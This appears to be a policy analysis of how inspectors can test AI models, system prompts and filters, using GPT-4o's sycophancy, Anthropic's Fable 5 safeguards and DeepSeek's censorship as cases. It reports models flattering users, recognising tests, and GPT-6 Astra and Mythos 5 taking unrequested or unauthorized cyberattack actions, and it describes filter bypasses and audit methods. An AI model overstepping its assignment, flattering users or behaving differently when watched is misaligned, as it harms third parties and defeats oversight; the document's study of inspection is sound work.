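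The rollback removed the April update completely, but the restored version kept whatever tendency to flatter it already had. For GPT-5, released on August 7, OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of test messages, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, where lower is better. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophantic answers were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. These are OpenAI's own figures, and the test may resemble the reward used in training. Even so, they suggest that GPT-4o still had a good deal of sycophancy to remove months after the rollback.

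How quickly a provider can change the trained layer depends on whether it already has the weights it wants. OpenAI needed about a day to return to a stored snapshot, but more than three months to release a model trained against the fault. An agreement should not rely on slow training to keep weights the same between inspections. A provider with two finished snapshots could show one to inspectors and deploy the other the same week.

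### How far models follow their specifications

The April episode was one large and visible departure from a specification. Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) looked for such departures systematically in *SpecEval*. They took 118 statements from documents by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had GPT-4.1 write test prompts for them, and kept 20 prompts per statement. They collected answers from 16 models by six developers and used language models to judge whether each answer complied with the statement.

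The study's minimum standard was that a developer's model should satisfy the developer's own behavior guidelines, as judged by another copy of the same model. Anthropic's models did so 81.6% of the time, OpenAI's 75.9% and Google's 64%. Google's figure is the hardest to interpret because its guidelines were rules from 2022 for an older system called Sparrow. Some failures came from the wording of a rule. OpenAI's specification called for only generic advice in emergencies, so the judges marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR.

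Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, ran a newer test for the company Confidential Core AI. They turned each rule into four test messages, ranging from a direct request to an adversarial one. GPT-4o violated the mandatory rules in OpenAI's Model Spec in 58 of 160 tests (36.2%). One Claude model violated the mandatory rules in Anthropic's document in 0 of 88 tests, and another did so in 3 of 87.

OpenAI could not have trained the GPT-4o snapshot on the version of the Model Spec used in the test, because the snapshot was sixteen months older. The GPT-4o figure is therefore less damning than it looks. For this reason, the test also included GPT-5.5, which is four months newer than the document. On a smaller set of the same rules, GPT-5.5 failed 31.7% of the time and GPT-4o failed 41.5%. The two Claude models failed 22.0% and 23.2% of the time, although Anthropic did not help write those rules.

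The exact percentages are uncertain. When other language models re-scored a sample, GPT-4o's failure rate ranged from 22.5% to 42.5%, depending on the judge. The method also tends to drop qualifications from rules, which inflates the number of violations. The ranking of models was much more stable than the scores. The results give an inspector good reason to treat a specification as a list of things to test.

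### Inspecting a trained disposition

An inspector could test the model alone for sycophancy by submitting the same essay to one snapshot many times, sometimes as the user's own work and sometimes as a stranger's, and counting how often the verdict improves when the user claims to be the author. Running the test on snapshots from before and after an update would show whether the new weights made the model more sycophantic. OpenAI already publishes some results for models alone, such as its estimate of how often GPT-5.4 Thinking's outputs would break OpenAI's content policies without the rest of its safety systems.

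One difficulty is that a model may recognize that it is being tested. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* found that GPT-5 reasoned about how its work would be graded in 48% of samples, and showed awareness of an alignment test in 14%. Apollo could not rule out that GPT-5 behaves better in these tests than in ordinary use.

Inspectors also have to know what to look for. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured in *AuditBench* how well an automated investigator finds a behavior it hasn't been told about. They made 56 models from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, using four combinations of training methods to instill each of 14 hidden behaviors and to train the model not to admit to it. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and set its system prompt before making ten guesses about the hidden behavior. The researchers repeated this 16 times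 per model.

With chat alone, the investigator made at least one correct guess in 35.5% of attempts. It reliably found constant flattery, which shows up in ordinary answers, but succeeded in only 17 of 64 attempts on a model that deferred to users when they were wrong. When it could also read the results of an automated tool that holds longer test conversations, it succeeded in 41. The best method overall, in which a second model wrote many varied pieces of text for the target to continue, succeeded in 58.0% of attempts across all behaviors. Flattery as blatant as GPT-4o's is therefore among the easier dispositions to detect, but a short inspection could miss a model that gives way only when a user insists on a mistake.

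Testing a model under opposing system prompts measures how firmly a disposition holds. The inspector asks the same questions under a prompt that encourages flattery and under one that calls for frank criticism. If the answers hardly differ, the behavior is probably well established in the weights. If a single sentence in the prompt reverses the behavior, compliance depends on the prompt. The test needs a control, because a model that ignores all system prompts would also appear firm. Stronger wording can change the results. In one of Apollo's tests, deception rose from 3.4% to 21% when the prompt gave the model a more strongly worded goal.

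Training data and reward records can reveal why a disposition arose, as they did in a later OpenAI investigation. OpenAI's models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins unusually often, especially for users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI compared answers from reinforcement learning with and without these words, and found one reward signal that scored answers with them higher. OpenAI removed that signal and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt of its coding tool, Codex, as a stopgap.

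A similar comparison in April 2025 might have shown that the thumbs signal favored agreeable answers. The reviewer would have needed the scores from every signal, their weights, and the results for the combined model, because each change looked harmless when OpenAI tested it separately. Only OpenAI has these records, and they may include users' conversations, so an outside inspector would probably have to examine them on the company's premises.

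Inspectors with access to the weights can also examine the computations inside the model. One tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks the model's internal activity into components that people can often interpret. In *AuditBench*, it helped the investigator find a hidden bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 attempts, compared with 1 of 16 by chat alone. However, two of the methods that only sent text to the model and read its replies found it in 15 of 16. Across the models that were easiest to audit, tools that examined internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger training against confession, they slightly lowered the average, partly because noisy results led the investigator to follow false leads. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that they implanted each behavior through narrow training, which may leave clearer traces than a disposition that emerges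 from ordinary post-training, as GPT-4o's flattery did. For now, inspectors can use internals to decide what to test, but finding nothing there is weak evidence that a model has no hidden disposition.

### Testing a configuration that no user meets

ChatGPT always runs the model with a system prompt, and many users also have a memory feature that carries details from old conversations into new ones. Testing the model alone leaves out both, and there is good evidence that this matters.

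In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025), 38 students at US colleges used a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers then asked five models for personal advice, with and without context from these chats, and had a language model judge whether the answers were too agreeable. When a model received a memory profile, a summary of what the chatbot had learned about the user, agreeable answers increased by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) also found that memory systems may increase sycophancy across separate conversations. OpenAI's post-mortem mentions cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

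A good test result for the model alone is therefore not enough to certify the product. But testing the product can't replace testing the model, because the product has no single configuration. Memory differs from user to user, API customers write their own system prompts, and in late April 2025 the prompt and the weights each changed within days. These configurations share the model snapshot, but a test result for the snapshot no longer applies if someone trains the weights further or compresses them.

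Jain and colleagues found that memory profiles affected some models strongly and GPT 5.1 hardly at all, so susceptibility to memory seems to be partly a result of training. To make the test more realistic, inspectors could give every snapshot the same invented memory profiles and long conversations, still without the provider's prompt or filters.

Inspectors could then put the same questions to the deployed product. If the snapshot fails and the product passes, compliance depends on the prompt or a filter, which inspectors then know to watch. If the snapshot passes and the product fails, something in the product is causing the violation. On the morning of April 28, 2025, this comparison would probably have shown that the product flattered less than it had on Saturday, although its weights had not improved.

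## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, one model with two sets of filters

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released a new model to the general public as Claude Fable 5 and to a small number of vetted organizations as Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests and risks, both versions run on the same weights and differ only in their safeguards. Anthropic published test results for both, so outsiders can see what the filters change.

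### What happens to a flagged request

In its launch announcement, Anthropic described classifiers for three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train a competing model). Anthropic's apps pass flagged requests to the older and less capable Claude Opus 4.8 and notify the user, as they later did with Opus 5. This handover is optional on the API, where the customer's software receives a code identifying the category of the refusal.

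The cybersecurity filter works in two stages. A probe, a small program that reads the main model's internal activity, screens all traffic and sends anything suspicious to a separate language model. The filter then combines the judgments of the probe and the language model to determine whether to block. Screening with the probe first presumably saves computation, because the language model reads only a fraction of the traffic. The probe also ties the filter to one model. Anthropic trained a separate probe to test similar filters on Opus 4.8.

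The handover limits how capable the help is but doesn't necessarily prevent it. Opus 4.8 may well answer a biology question that Fable 5's filter has flagged, if Opus 4.8's own training and filters allow it. If a norm prohibited a certain kind of help entirely, inspectors would have to test Opus 4.8 as well.

The name "Mythos 5" also covers more than one configuration. Members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for organizations that protect critical software, get the model without the cybersecurity filters. Anthropic planned a second version for selected biology researchers, with the biology and chemistry filters removed and the cybersecurity filters left on. A certificate for Mythos 5 would have to specify which version the inspectors tested.

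### The same weights with filters on and off

Anthropic reported at launch that the classifiers triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. The paired results in the system card show how much that rate depends on what people use the model for.

| Test | Mythos 5, filters off | Fable 5, filters on | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (repairing real software) | 80.3% | 80.0% | 69.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (tasks on a command line) | 88.0% | 84.3% | 82.7% |
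| OSWorld-Verified (operating a computer) | 85.0% | 85.0% | 83.4% |
| Harmless answers to harmful requests, without a system prompt | 97.09% | 96.94% | 97.46% |

The filters made almost no difference to software repair or computer use. On Terminal-Bench they flagged 20.9% of trials, which Opus 4.8 then finished, and the score fell by 3.7 points. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine, they flagged 407 of 410 attempts. They flagged nothing in a simulated vending-machine business. A security engineer and a shopkeeper would therefore have such different experiences of Fable 5 that an average would not describe either one.

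The test in the last row of the table covers 16 policy areas, but the new filters cover only a few subjects. So the difference between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 being within the margin of error doesn't mean the filters failed. Inspectors who want to measure a filter need plenty of requests on the subject it covers. The system prompt in Anthropic's app had more effect on the test results than the filters did. With it, Fable 5's rate of harmless answers rose to 98.51%, while its rate of refusing legitimate requests rose from 0.01% to 0.49%.

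They also need to know when the filter acts. In ExploitBench, the flag came after an average of 27 turns, where a turn is one step by the model in a long task. A detection rate of over 99% does not measure how much useful work the model had done by then. Anthropic separately reported that Fable 5 made no progress on its cybersecurity tests when the filters blocked answers outright, but nobody tried to get around the filters in those tests.

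### The intervention that users could not see

Anthropic left a fourth safeguard out of its launch announcement but disclosed it on page 13 of the system card, as Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* pointed out. The company has since rewritten the passage, but Willison (2026) preserved the original. Under that version, Anthropic would limit the model's effectiveness on requests aimed at developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing specialized chips. Fable 5 would still answer, but less well, and users would not be notified. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

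Anthropic said it might weaken the answers by, for example, modifying the prompt or using steering vectors, which push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction while it writes. Another example was parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which changes behavior by training a small number of weights, often ones added for the purpose. The safeguard therefore did not fit into one layer, since it selected requests as a filter does but could act through the prompt or the model's own computation. Someone who read the published system prompt and tested the ordinary snapshot could have missed it.

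Random testing would probably have missed it too. If an intervention affects 0.03% of requests, the chance that a random sample of n requests contains at least one affected request is:

1 − (1 − 0.0003)ⁿ

This reaches 95% at about 10,000 requests. Even then, the tester would see only a disappointing answer, which could have many ordinary causes. A better test would compare the model's scores on the same AI development tasks with and without the intervention, but it would require the provider's help.

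Researchers objected within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Nathan Lambert, who works on open models and called it "appalling" to lose access to leading models in an underhand way. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for the same kind of research while sabotaging others who tried. Because the limits were secret, researchers who measured Fable 5's skill at AI development would also have underestimated it without knowing.

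Anthropic apologized and made the safeguard visible. Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as in the other areas. The company said, in an explanation reproduced by Willison (2026), that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible one can be narrower and cause fewer false positives (harmless requests flagged by mistake). This is a real advantage, and Anthropic warned when it announced the change that users might see more false positives. But Anthropic could have hidden the safeguard from users while giving inspectors its rules and examples of weakened answers in confidence.

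The revised system card records the replacement in a change log but does not reproduce the original description. A section on the model's welfare, however, still mentions that the first version modified the model's capabilities while it was running. Without Willison's quotation, a later reader would have trouble finding out what Anthropic first told its customers.

### The export controls of June 12

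Three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026) reports that the order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and that the company received no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

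Outsiders knew of the order mainly through Anthropic. The government had not published it when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) appeared. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks government measures, relies on Anthropic's statement for its June 12 entry and marks that source as non-official.

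The government acted after a partner, which Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026) identifies as Amazon, reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Officials thought the method gave Fable 5 the capabilities of Mythos 5, but Anthropic disagreed. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. However, Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

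The disagreement was about what counts as a failure. The filter failed if the norm is that Fable 5 must not do any work of this kind. If the norm is only that it must not give attackers anything they can't already get elsewhere, Anthropic's own comparison suggests that the filter did not fail.

The government relaxed the order in stages. On June 26 it allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5, the version with fewer filters, for a set of approved US organizations, so control over who used the model took the place of a filter. The government lifted the controls completely on June 30, and Fable 5, the public version, returned the next day, but only with a new cybersecurity classifier.

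Anthropic said the new classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested both the old safeguards and the new ones. Anthropic reports, without giving figures, that CAISI's researchers agreed both sets were "extraordinarily strong". Because this verdict also covers the old safeguards, it does not show what officials thought the new classifier needed to fix.

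The terms that became public are just as general. Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow* draws on a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that Reuters had seen. According to the letter, Anthropic no longer needed an export licence and had agreed to detect and address security risks, work with the government on standards and future releases, and report malicious activity. The quoted terms include no maximum error rate and no description of a required filter. Lutnick wrote publicly that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

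Anthropic separately promised to give the government early access to new models and their safeguards, and to share safeguards built in response to serious failures so that officials could test them. This arrangement may work well between one company and its own government, but another state could not use it to check anything because it would see neither the standard nor the results.

Anthropic has kept changing the filters since then, and on September 1 it released Fable 5.1, according to 9to5Mac's *Anthropic upgrades Claude with new Fable 5.1 model, details here* (2026). The June results can't be assumed to hold for that version. If the weights changed, Anthropic would probably have had to retrain the probe or at least check that it still worked.

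### What a filter can hide

The clearest example comes from OpenAI, which combines trained refusals, classifiers and later detection of misuse to protect its models against cyber abuse. Before GPT-6 Astra's release in September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested the model with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off.

The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of simulated runs. Such an attack tampers with software that other people rely on. Nobody had asked Astra to do this, and the targets were outside its assignment. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs.

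Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* contrasts outside tests of this kind with OpenAI's launch announcement. OpenAI reported that Sol went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. The outside tests rank the two models in the opposite order, though both sets of figures may be accurate because the tests were different.

An ordinary user of the public product might never see this tendency, because a filter that blocks advanced cybersecurity work would stop the task before it arose. Suppose a model violates a norm in a share v of cases, and a filter misses a share m of those violations. The product then violates the norm at the rate:

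v × m

With v = 29.2% and an invented m of 1%, the result is about 0.3%. A model with no filter that violated the norm in 0.3% of cases would get the same score. Switching off the first model's filter would increase its violations a hundredfold.

The Astra result does not show how many of these attacks OpenAI's classifiers would have stopped. Measuring that would require a matching test with the classifiers on. OpenAI designed them mainly to detect abuse by users, and they might work less well against a model that goes beyond a legitimate assignment on its own.

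Testing without filters can also be dangerous. In July and August, UK AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models. In ten of those runs, agents (models that carry out many-step tasks on their own) took a total of 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations on the internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol, with its cyber classifiers disabled, took the other two. UK AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. According to OpenAI, the institute had allowed live internet access so that agents could download tools, and the instructions had named several systems as out of scope.

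The counts can't be used to rank the models without the number of runs for each. But Fable 5, the public version, has the same weights as Mythos 5, so whatever trained disposition contributed to those 17 actions is presumably present in it too, behind more filters.

### Arguments for and against filters

Filters can be precise. In the paired tests, Fable 5 kept nearly all of its skill at software repair but lost its advantage over Opus 4.8 in cyberattacks. Training the model to refuse cyberattack work could easily have made it more cautious about ordinary programming.

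Filters can also be fixed quickly. Anthropic announced a replacement for the hidden safeguard within two days of launch and built the new cybersecurity classifier in less than three weeks. By comparison, OpenAI took more than three months to release a model trained to avoid GPT-4o's flattery.

A provider can also give different users different filters without training a separate model for each group. For example, a hospital laboratory and an anonymous account could use the same weights under different restrictions. Someone still has to choose the groups, and during the June episode Sam Altman of OpenAI objected to "the government picking the customers".

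The evidence on robustness is fairly good, though most of it comes from Anthropic. Its automated attacker completed 5% of a set of short cyber tasks using Fable 5, compared with 57% using Opus 4.8 with its normal filters. In a public competition, people made about 100,000 attempts against similar filters on Opus 4.8. They succeeded on only two individual tasks and found no universal jailbreak, meaning a method that works on most or all of the forbidden tasks. According to Quartz, Anthropic said that outside testers, including UK AISI, had also found no universal jailbreak before launch.

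UK AISI was less reassuring in the system card, reporting that its testers got answers to single cybersecurity questions within a few hours. After about two more days, they sometimes got the model through several steps of a malicious task, though they could not reliably get it to complete long ones. The institute described these results as interim and warned against judging the filters' strength by the time taken. The results suggest that the filters make misuse slower and harder but do not rule it out.

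The most obvious drawback of filters is false positives, which are hard to avoid when prohibited requests are rare. In an invented example, 100 of 100,000 requests are prohibited. A classifier that catches 99% of the prohibited requests and wrongly flags 2% of the rest will flag 99 prohibited requests and 1,998 harmless ones, so about 95% of the flagged requests will be harmless. Anthropic accepted this kind of trade-off when it set Fable 5 to hand over most requests about biology and chemistry, because it wanted to release the model quickly.

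Dependence on the operator is a more serious weakness for an agreement between states, because filters can differ between hosts and a copy of the weights does not include them. Anthropic acknowledges in the system card that a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of gaining access to the unfiltered biological capabilities, for example by stealing the weights.

### Inspecting a filter

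Inspectors would start with the threshold. A typical classifier gives each request a score s, and the filter blocks the request if s is at least as high as a threshold t. Two error rates depend on t:

- the miss rate, which is the share of prohibited requests with s < t;
- the false positive rate, which is the share of permitted requests with s ≥ t.

Lowering the threshold t reduces misses and increases false positives. Anthropic calls deliberately blocking requests that are probably harmless a "safety margin", and it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A threshold of 0.5 may be strict for one classifier and lenient for another, or for a retrained version of the same one, so an agreement should set maximum error rates and have the provider report which threshold meets them.

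To measure those rates, inspectors need requests that the provider has not used to build or adjust the filter. Anthropic's figure of over 99% for its new classifier covers one reported technique, so it doesn't measure the miss rate across all prohibited requests. A good test set would also include harmless requests that resemble prohibited ones, such as a request to fix a security fault in the user's own website.

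Inspectors need a large sample to show that a filter rarely misses prohibited requests. If the filter misses none of n independent prohibited requests, they can be 95% confident that its true miss rate is below about 3/n. They would therefore need about 300 requests with no misses to support a limit of 1%, and about 3,000 for a limit of 0.1%. Many versions of the same request provide less evidence than the same number of independent requests.

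Held-out requests may also lose their value once inspectors have used them. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days. It has promised not to train new Claude models on the data, but it uses the data to defend against new attacks and reduce false positives. An inspector's requests could therefore influence the next version of the filter. Inspectors could write new requests for each visit or require the provider not to use theirs for these purposes.

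A change log helps inspectors determine whether an old result still applies. Anthropic's system card calls the Fable 5 safeguard results "a point-in-time snapshot" from early June and notes that filters vary by surface and change on a different schedule from models. By early August, Anthropic had changed at least three filters: the AI development filter in June, the cybersecurity filter by July 1 and the biology filter on August 6. The Terminal-Bench result, in which 20.9% of trials were flagged, predates the stricter cybersecurity classifier.

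The public logs attached to system cards don't solve this problem. The log in Anthropic's card ends on June 25, before the new cybersecurity classifier went into use. The September 9 entries in the log of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) clarify how the company tested the model. Both logs track edits to the cards rather than changes to the filters. Like a good prompt history, a log of the filter itself would record each change, the reason for it and where it applied. It would also give the error rates before and after each change, and keep the old descriptions.

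Paired tests then show how much compliance depends on the filters. Inspectors send the same requests to the same model snapshot with the filters off and with them on, keeping the system prompt and tools the same. They repeat each request because answers vary by chance. For a product such as Fable 5, they should test the filtered version twice, once with flagged requests blocked and once with those requests passed to Opus 4.8 as usual. Otherwise a good answer from Opus 4.8 could be credited to Fable 5. They should also record which model wrote each answer.

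Inspectors can avoid some of the random variation by running the filter without letting it block anything. The model works through the task in a contained environment, and the classifier records what it would have blocked and at which turn. Each run then shows both what the model would do without the filter and how far it would have got before the filter stopped it.

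## DeepSeek's political refusals in the app and in the published weights

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. People could use it through DeepSeek's own app, website and API, or they could download the weights. As Stanford University's research institute HAI explains, anyone can run such open-weight models outside the developer's app or API and modify them. Outsiders can therefore remove the provider's system prompt and filters from R1 and see what behavior remains, which only Anthropic could do with Fable 5. Most of the research concerns R1's answers on subjects that the Chinese government treats as sensitive, such as Taiwan or the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989.

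### What DeepSeek's own service adds

In early 2025, users of the app reported that some answers appeared and were then replaced by a short message saying the subject was beyond the chatbot's scope. A language model can only add text, so an output filter must have removed these answers after the model had generated at least part of them.

DeepSeek's API also showed signs of a filter. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested R1 on 646 sensitive topics through the API in February and March 2025. The Mandarin prompts requested comment on each topic as a social issue in China, and a control version left out the reference to China. Some requests returned only the error message "Content Exists Risk". A model trained to refuse normally does so in a sentence, so the error message suggests that it came from software around the model.

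Alibaba, another Chinese developer, also seems to add a layer of restrictions on its website. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) put 10,030 political questions to QwQ-32B, an Alibaba model with public weights. Outside Alibaba's website, the model clearly refused only 13, mostly about Tiananmen. It was much stricter on the website. The researchers noticed this gap for Chinese web chatbots in general but did not measure it, and they could not see how the added layer worked.

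### What remains in R1's weights

Accounts conflict on how R1 behaves outside DeepSeek's service. CSET states that R1's refusals to criticize the ruling party disappeared when people downloaded the weights and ran them themselves. It attributes the refusals to a layer that filtered or rewrote the answers, but does not describe any test.

The security company Promptfoo came to the opposite conclusion in January 2025. It asked DeepSeek 1,156 questions and found that Communist Party policy was reflected "even in the open-source model", according to The Washington Times (2025). But its questions may have tested more than political restriction. Naseh and colleagues examined what appears to be the same set, 1,156 public prompts about subjects sensitive to the party, and found that OpenAI's o3-mini-high also declined about 83% of them. Many of the prompts asked for something harmful that most models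 would refuse in any political context.

*R1dacted* tried to avoid this problem. Naseh and colleagues used an archive of articles deleted from the Chinese internet to draw up a list of 96 subjects. They collected questions on these subjects from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o, and dropped any that one or more of three American models flagged as unsafe. They then kept only the 10,030 questions that R1 censored, so R1's censorship rate on this set is 100% by construction.

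GPT-4.1 wrote 30 new questions on each of 96 subjects, 2,880 in total, to measure how often R1 censors. R1 censored every question on 66 of the subjects and more than 90% of the questions on 86. The lowest rate was 66.67%, for the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign of forced industrialization. These rates apply to very sensitive subjects and are weak evidence of how R1 handles politics in general.

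R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers. The study counted an answer as censored if the reasoning was blank and the answer was either a stock statement favorable to China or an explicit refusal. When asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, for example, R1 replied that Taiwan had belonged to China since ancient times. Stock statements made up 97.3% of the censored answers in the collection of 10,030, and refusals made up 2.7%.

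This may explain much of the disagreement with CSET. Someone who ran the weights and looked for refusals would rarely have found one, and might have mistaken a stock statement for an ordinary answer.

People may also have been testing different models. The full R1 has 671 billion weights, far too many for a home computer. Someone who tried "R1" on a laptop was probably running one of six smaller models that DeepSeek released with R1 in their names, which it distilled using about 800,000 examples. These models gave censored answers to between 0.15% and 0.30% of the 10,030 questions.

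Whether R1 censors a subject also depends on the task. Naseh and colleagues saw no censorship when they asked R1 to summarize or translate 1,965 deleted articles and 55 Wikipedia pages on sensitive subjects. A journalist who used R1 only to translate a banned article could have concluded that the model was unrestricted.

*R1dacted* is the better evidence on the full model because it reports its questions and counts. It describes its experiments as tests of released open weights. Even if a cloud company hosted R1 for the researchers and added its own filter, that filter is unlikely to have written statements supporting China's claim to Taiwan. DeepSeek most likely restricted R1 twice, by training it to give official answers and by running a filter over its own service. CSET's explanation fits the answers that vanished from the app but not the stock statements.

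### Newer models and different measures

DeepSeek has released several models since R1, and the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, found that its models were giving more and more template answers on sensitive issues. The main example was R1-0528, the May 2025 update. CAISI, the US testing center that also examined Fable 5's safeguards, called R1-0528 the most censored Chinese model it had tested as of December 2025. In an earlier evaluation, CAISI found that R1, R1-0528 and the later V3.1 repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading party narratives as American models did. CAISI is part of the US government, which competes with China in AI, and the commerce secretary presented that evaluation as proof of American dominance, but CAISI's findings agree with those of academic researchers.

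Academic studies have measured refusals by DeepSeek's models in different ways. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, each in 100 separate conversations. They took the questions from events censored on Chinese social media, human rights reports and blocked Wikipedia pages. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tracked several models' responses on a broad range of social issues from July to September 2025.

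Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, used pairs of nearly identical requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activities, such as organizing a petition. The requests in each pair differed only in the names of the cities and the term for the government, which placed the activity in China, a foreign democracy or an invented country. A model that is merely cautious about politics should treat all three versions alike.

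| Study | DeepSeek model | Requests | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naseh and colleagues | V3, on Microsoft's Azure cloud | 10,030 questions that R1 had censored | 13.4%, including stock statements |
| Pan and Xu | A 2025 model | 145 questions about Chinese politics, in Chinese | About 36% |
| *Longitudinal Monitoring* | The version available in mid-2025 | Social issues of many kinds | 2.5% in English, 2.7% in Chinese |
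| Liu and colleagues | A model tested alongside others from 2026 | Requests for help with political activity | 90.3% when set in China, 11.1% when set abroad |

The percentages differ so much largely because the studies used different questions. In *Longitudinal Monitoring*, DeepSeek's overall refusal rate was lower than GPT-4.1's 3.9%, but DeepSeek's refusals clustered on Chinese political topics. Its low average is therefore as uninformative as the average for Fable 5's filters.

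Refusal rates also depend on how a refusal is defined. Pan and Xu looked for typical refusal phrases in answers of up to 100 characters, so a long official statement would not have counted. They recorded false or evasive content separately, and judged about 22% of DeepSeek's answers completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the non-Chinese models. Counting only refusals would miss answers like that of one Chinese model, which called Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, a Japanese scientist.

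Liu and colleagues' design is the most useful for an inspector because it separates a political rule from general caution. It also showed that the Chinese models refused requests to mobilize people more often than requests to express an opinion, even when the mobilization supported the government. The models could tell the two kinds of request apart when asked to classify them instead of helping with them, but they still refused some requests that only criticized the government. In a broader comparison of Chinese and American models, the gap between them was 18.4 percentage points wider for political requests than for other harmful ones, but a difference of that size could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.243).

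The language of the question can also change the result. Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, agreed with about 26% of party talking points in CAISI's test when asked in Chinese, but with 7% in English. R1 censored 99.57% of the 10,030 questions in Chinese translation, 81.34% in Korean and 61.16% in Farsi. Liu and colleagues found that Chinese models asked in Chinese more often changed the subject than refused outright. Testing in one language could therefore miss a restriction or misidentify its form.

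These results indicate that DeepSeek's newer models are still politically restricted, but they reveal less about whether the restriction is in the weights or in the software around them. Liu and colleagues counted blocks by a provider's content review as refusals, and they acknowledge that their experiments cannot separate the two. The model behind a DeepSeek API name can also change. CAISI could have tested the weights separately in 2026, when it ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on cloud hardware without DeepSeek's service, but its evaluation covers capability and cost and includes no censorship result.

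### What Chinese rules require at each layer

DeepSeek has a legal reason to restrict its models. According to Pan and Xu, China's 2023 rules on generative AI ban content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before they open to the public. In 2024, 238 services completed this process.

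The detailed tests are in the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard that took effect on November 1, 2025. The GB/T prefix in its number means that the standard is recommended rather than mandatory, but it supports the compulsory registration process. DeepSeek helped draft it. The standard lists 31 risks in training data and answers, from inciting separatism to discrimination and copyright infringement.

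| What inspectors check | What the provider must do or prepare | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Reject any source with more than 5% prohibited material; filter all data before training | 96% acceptable in at least 4,000 items checked by hand; 98% acceptable in at least 10% of the data checked by software |
| Content of the model's answers | At least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks, updated monthly | 90% acceptable on at least 1,000 questions, checked once by hand and once by software |
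| Refusals | At least 500 questions the model should refuse and 500 it should answer, updated monthly | At least 95% refused of the first kind and at most 5% of the second, with at least 300 questions of each |
| Users' input | Keyword lists, classifiers or other means of detecting prohibited input | Documents that specify how detection works |

The keyword library must contain at least 10,000 terms, and the provider must update it at least once a week. Providers must also suspend service to users who repeatedly enter prohibited material, and must employ staff to monitor quality and follow changes in national policy.

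The standard's 90% requirement is close to a test of the model alone, because it applies to content that comes directly from the model without further processing. A provider therefore cannot meet the requirement by blocking bad answers with an output filter. A provider could still meet it with a system prompt, because the definition rules out processing the answer afterward but not giving the model instructions beforehand. The standard sets no separate requirement for system prompts.

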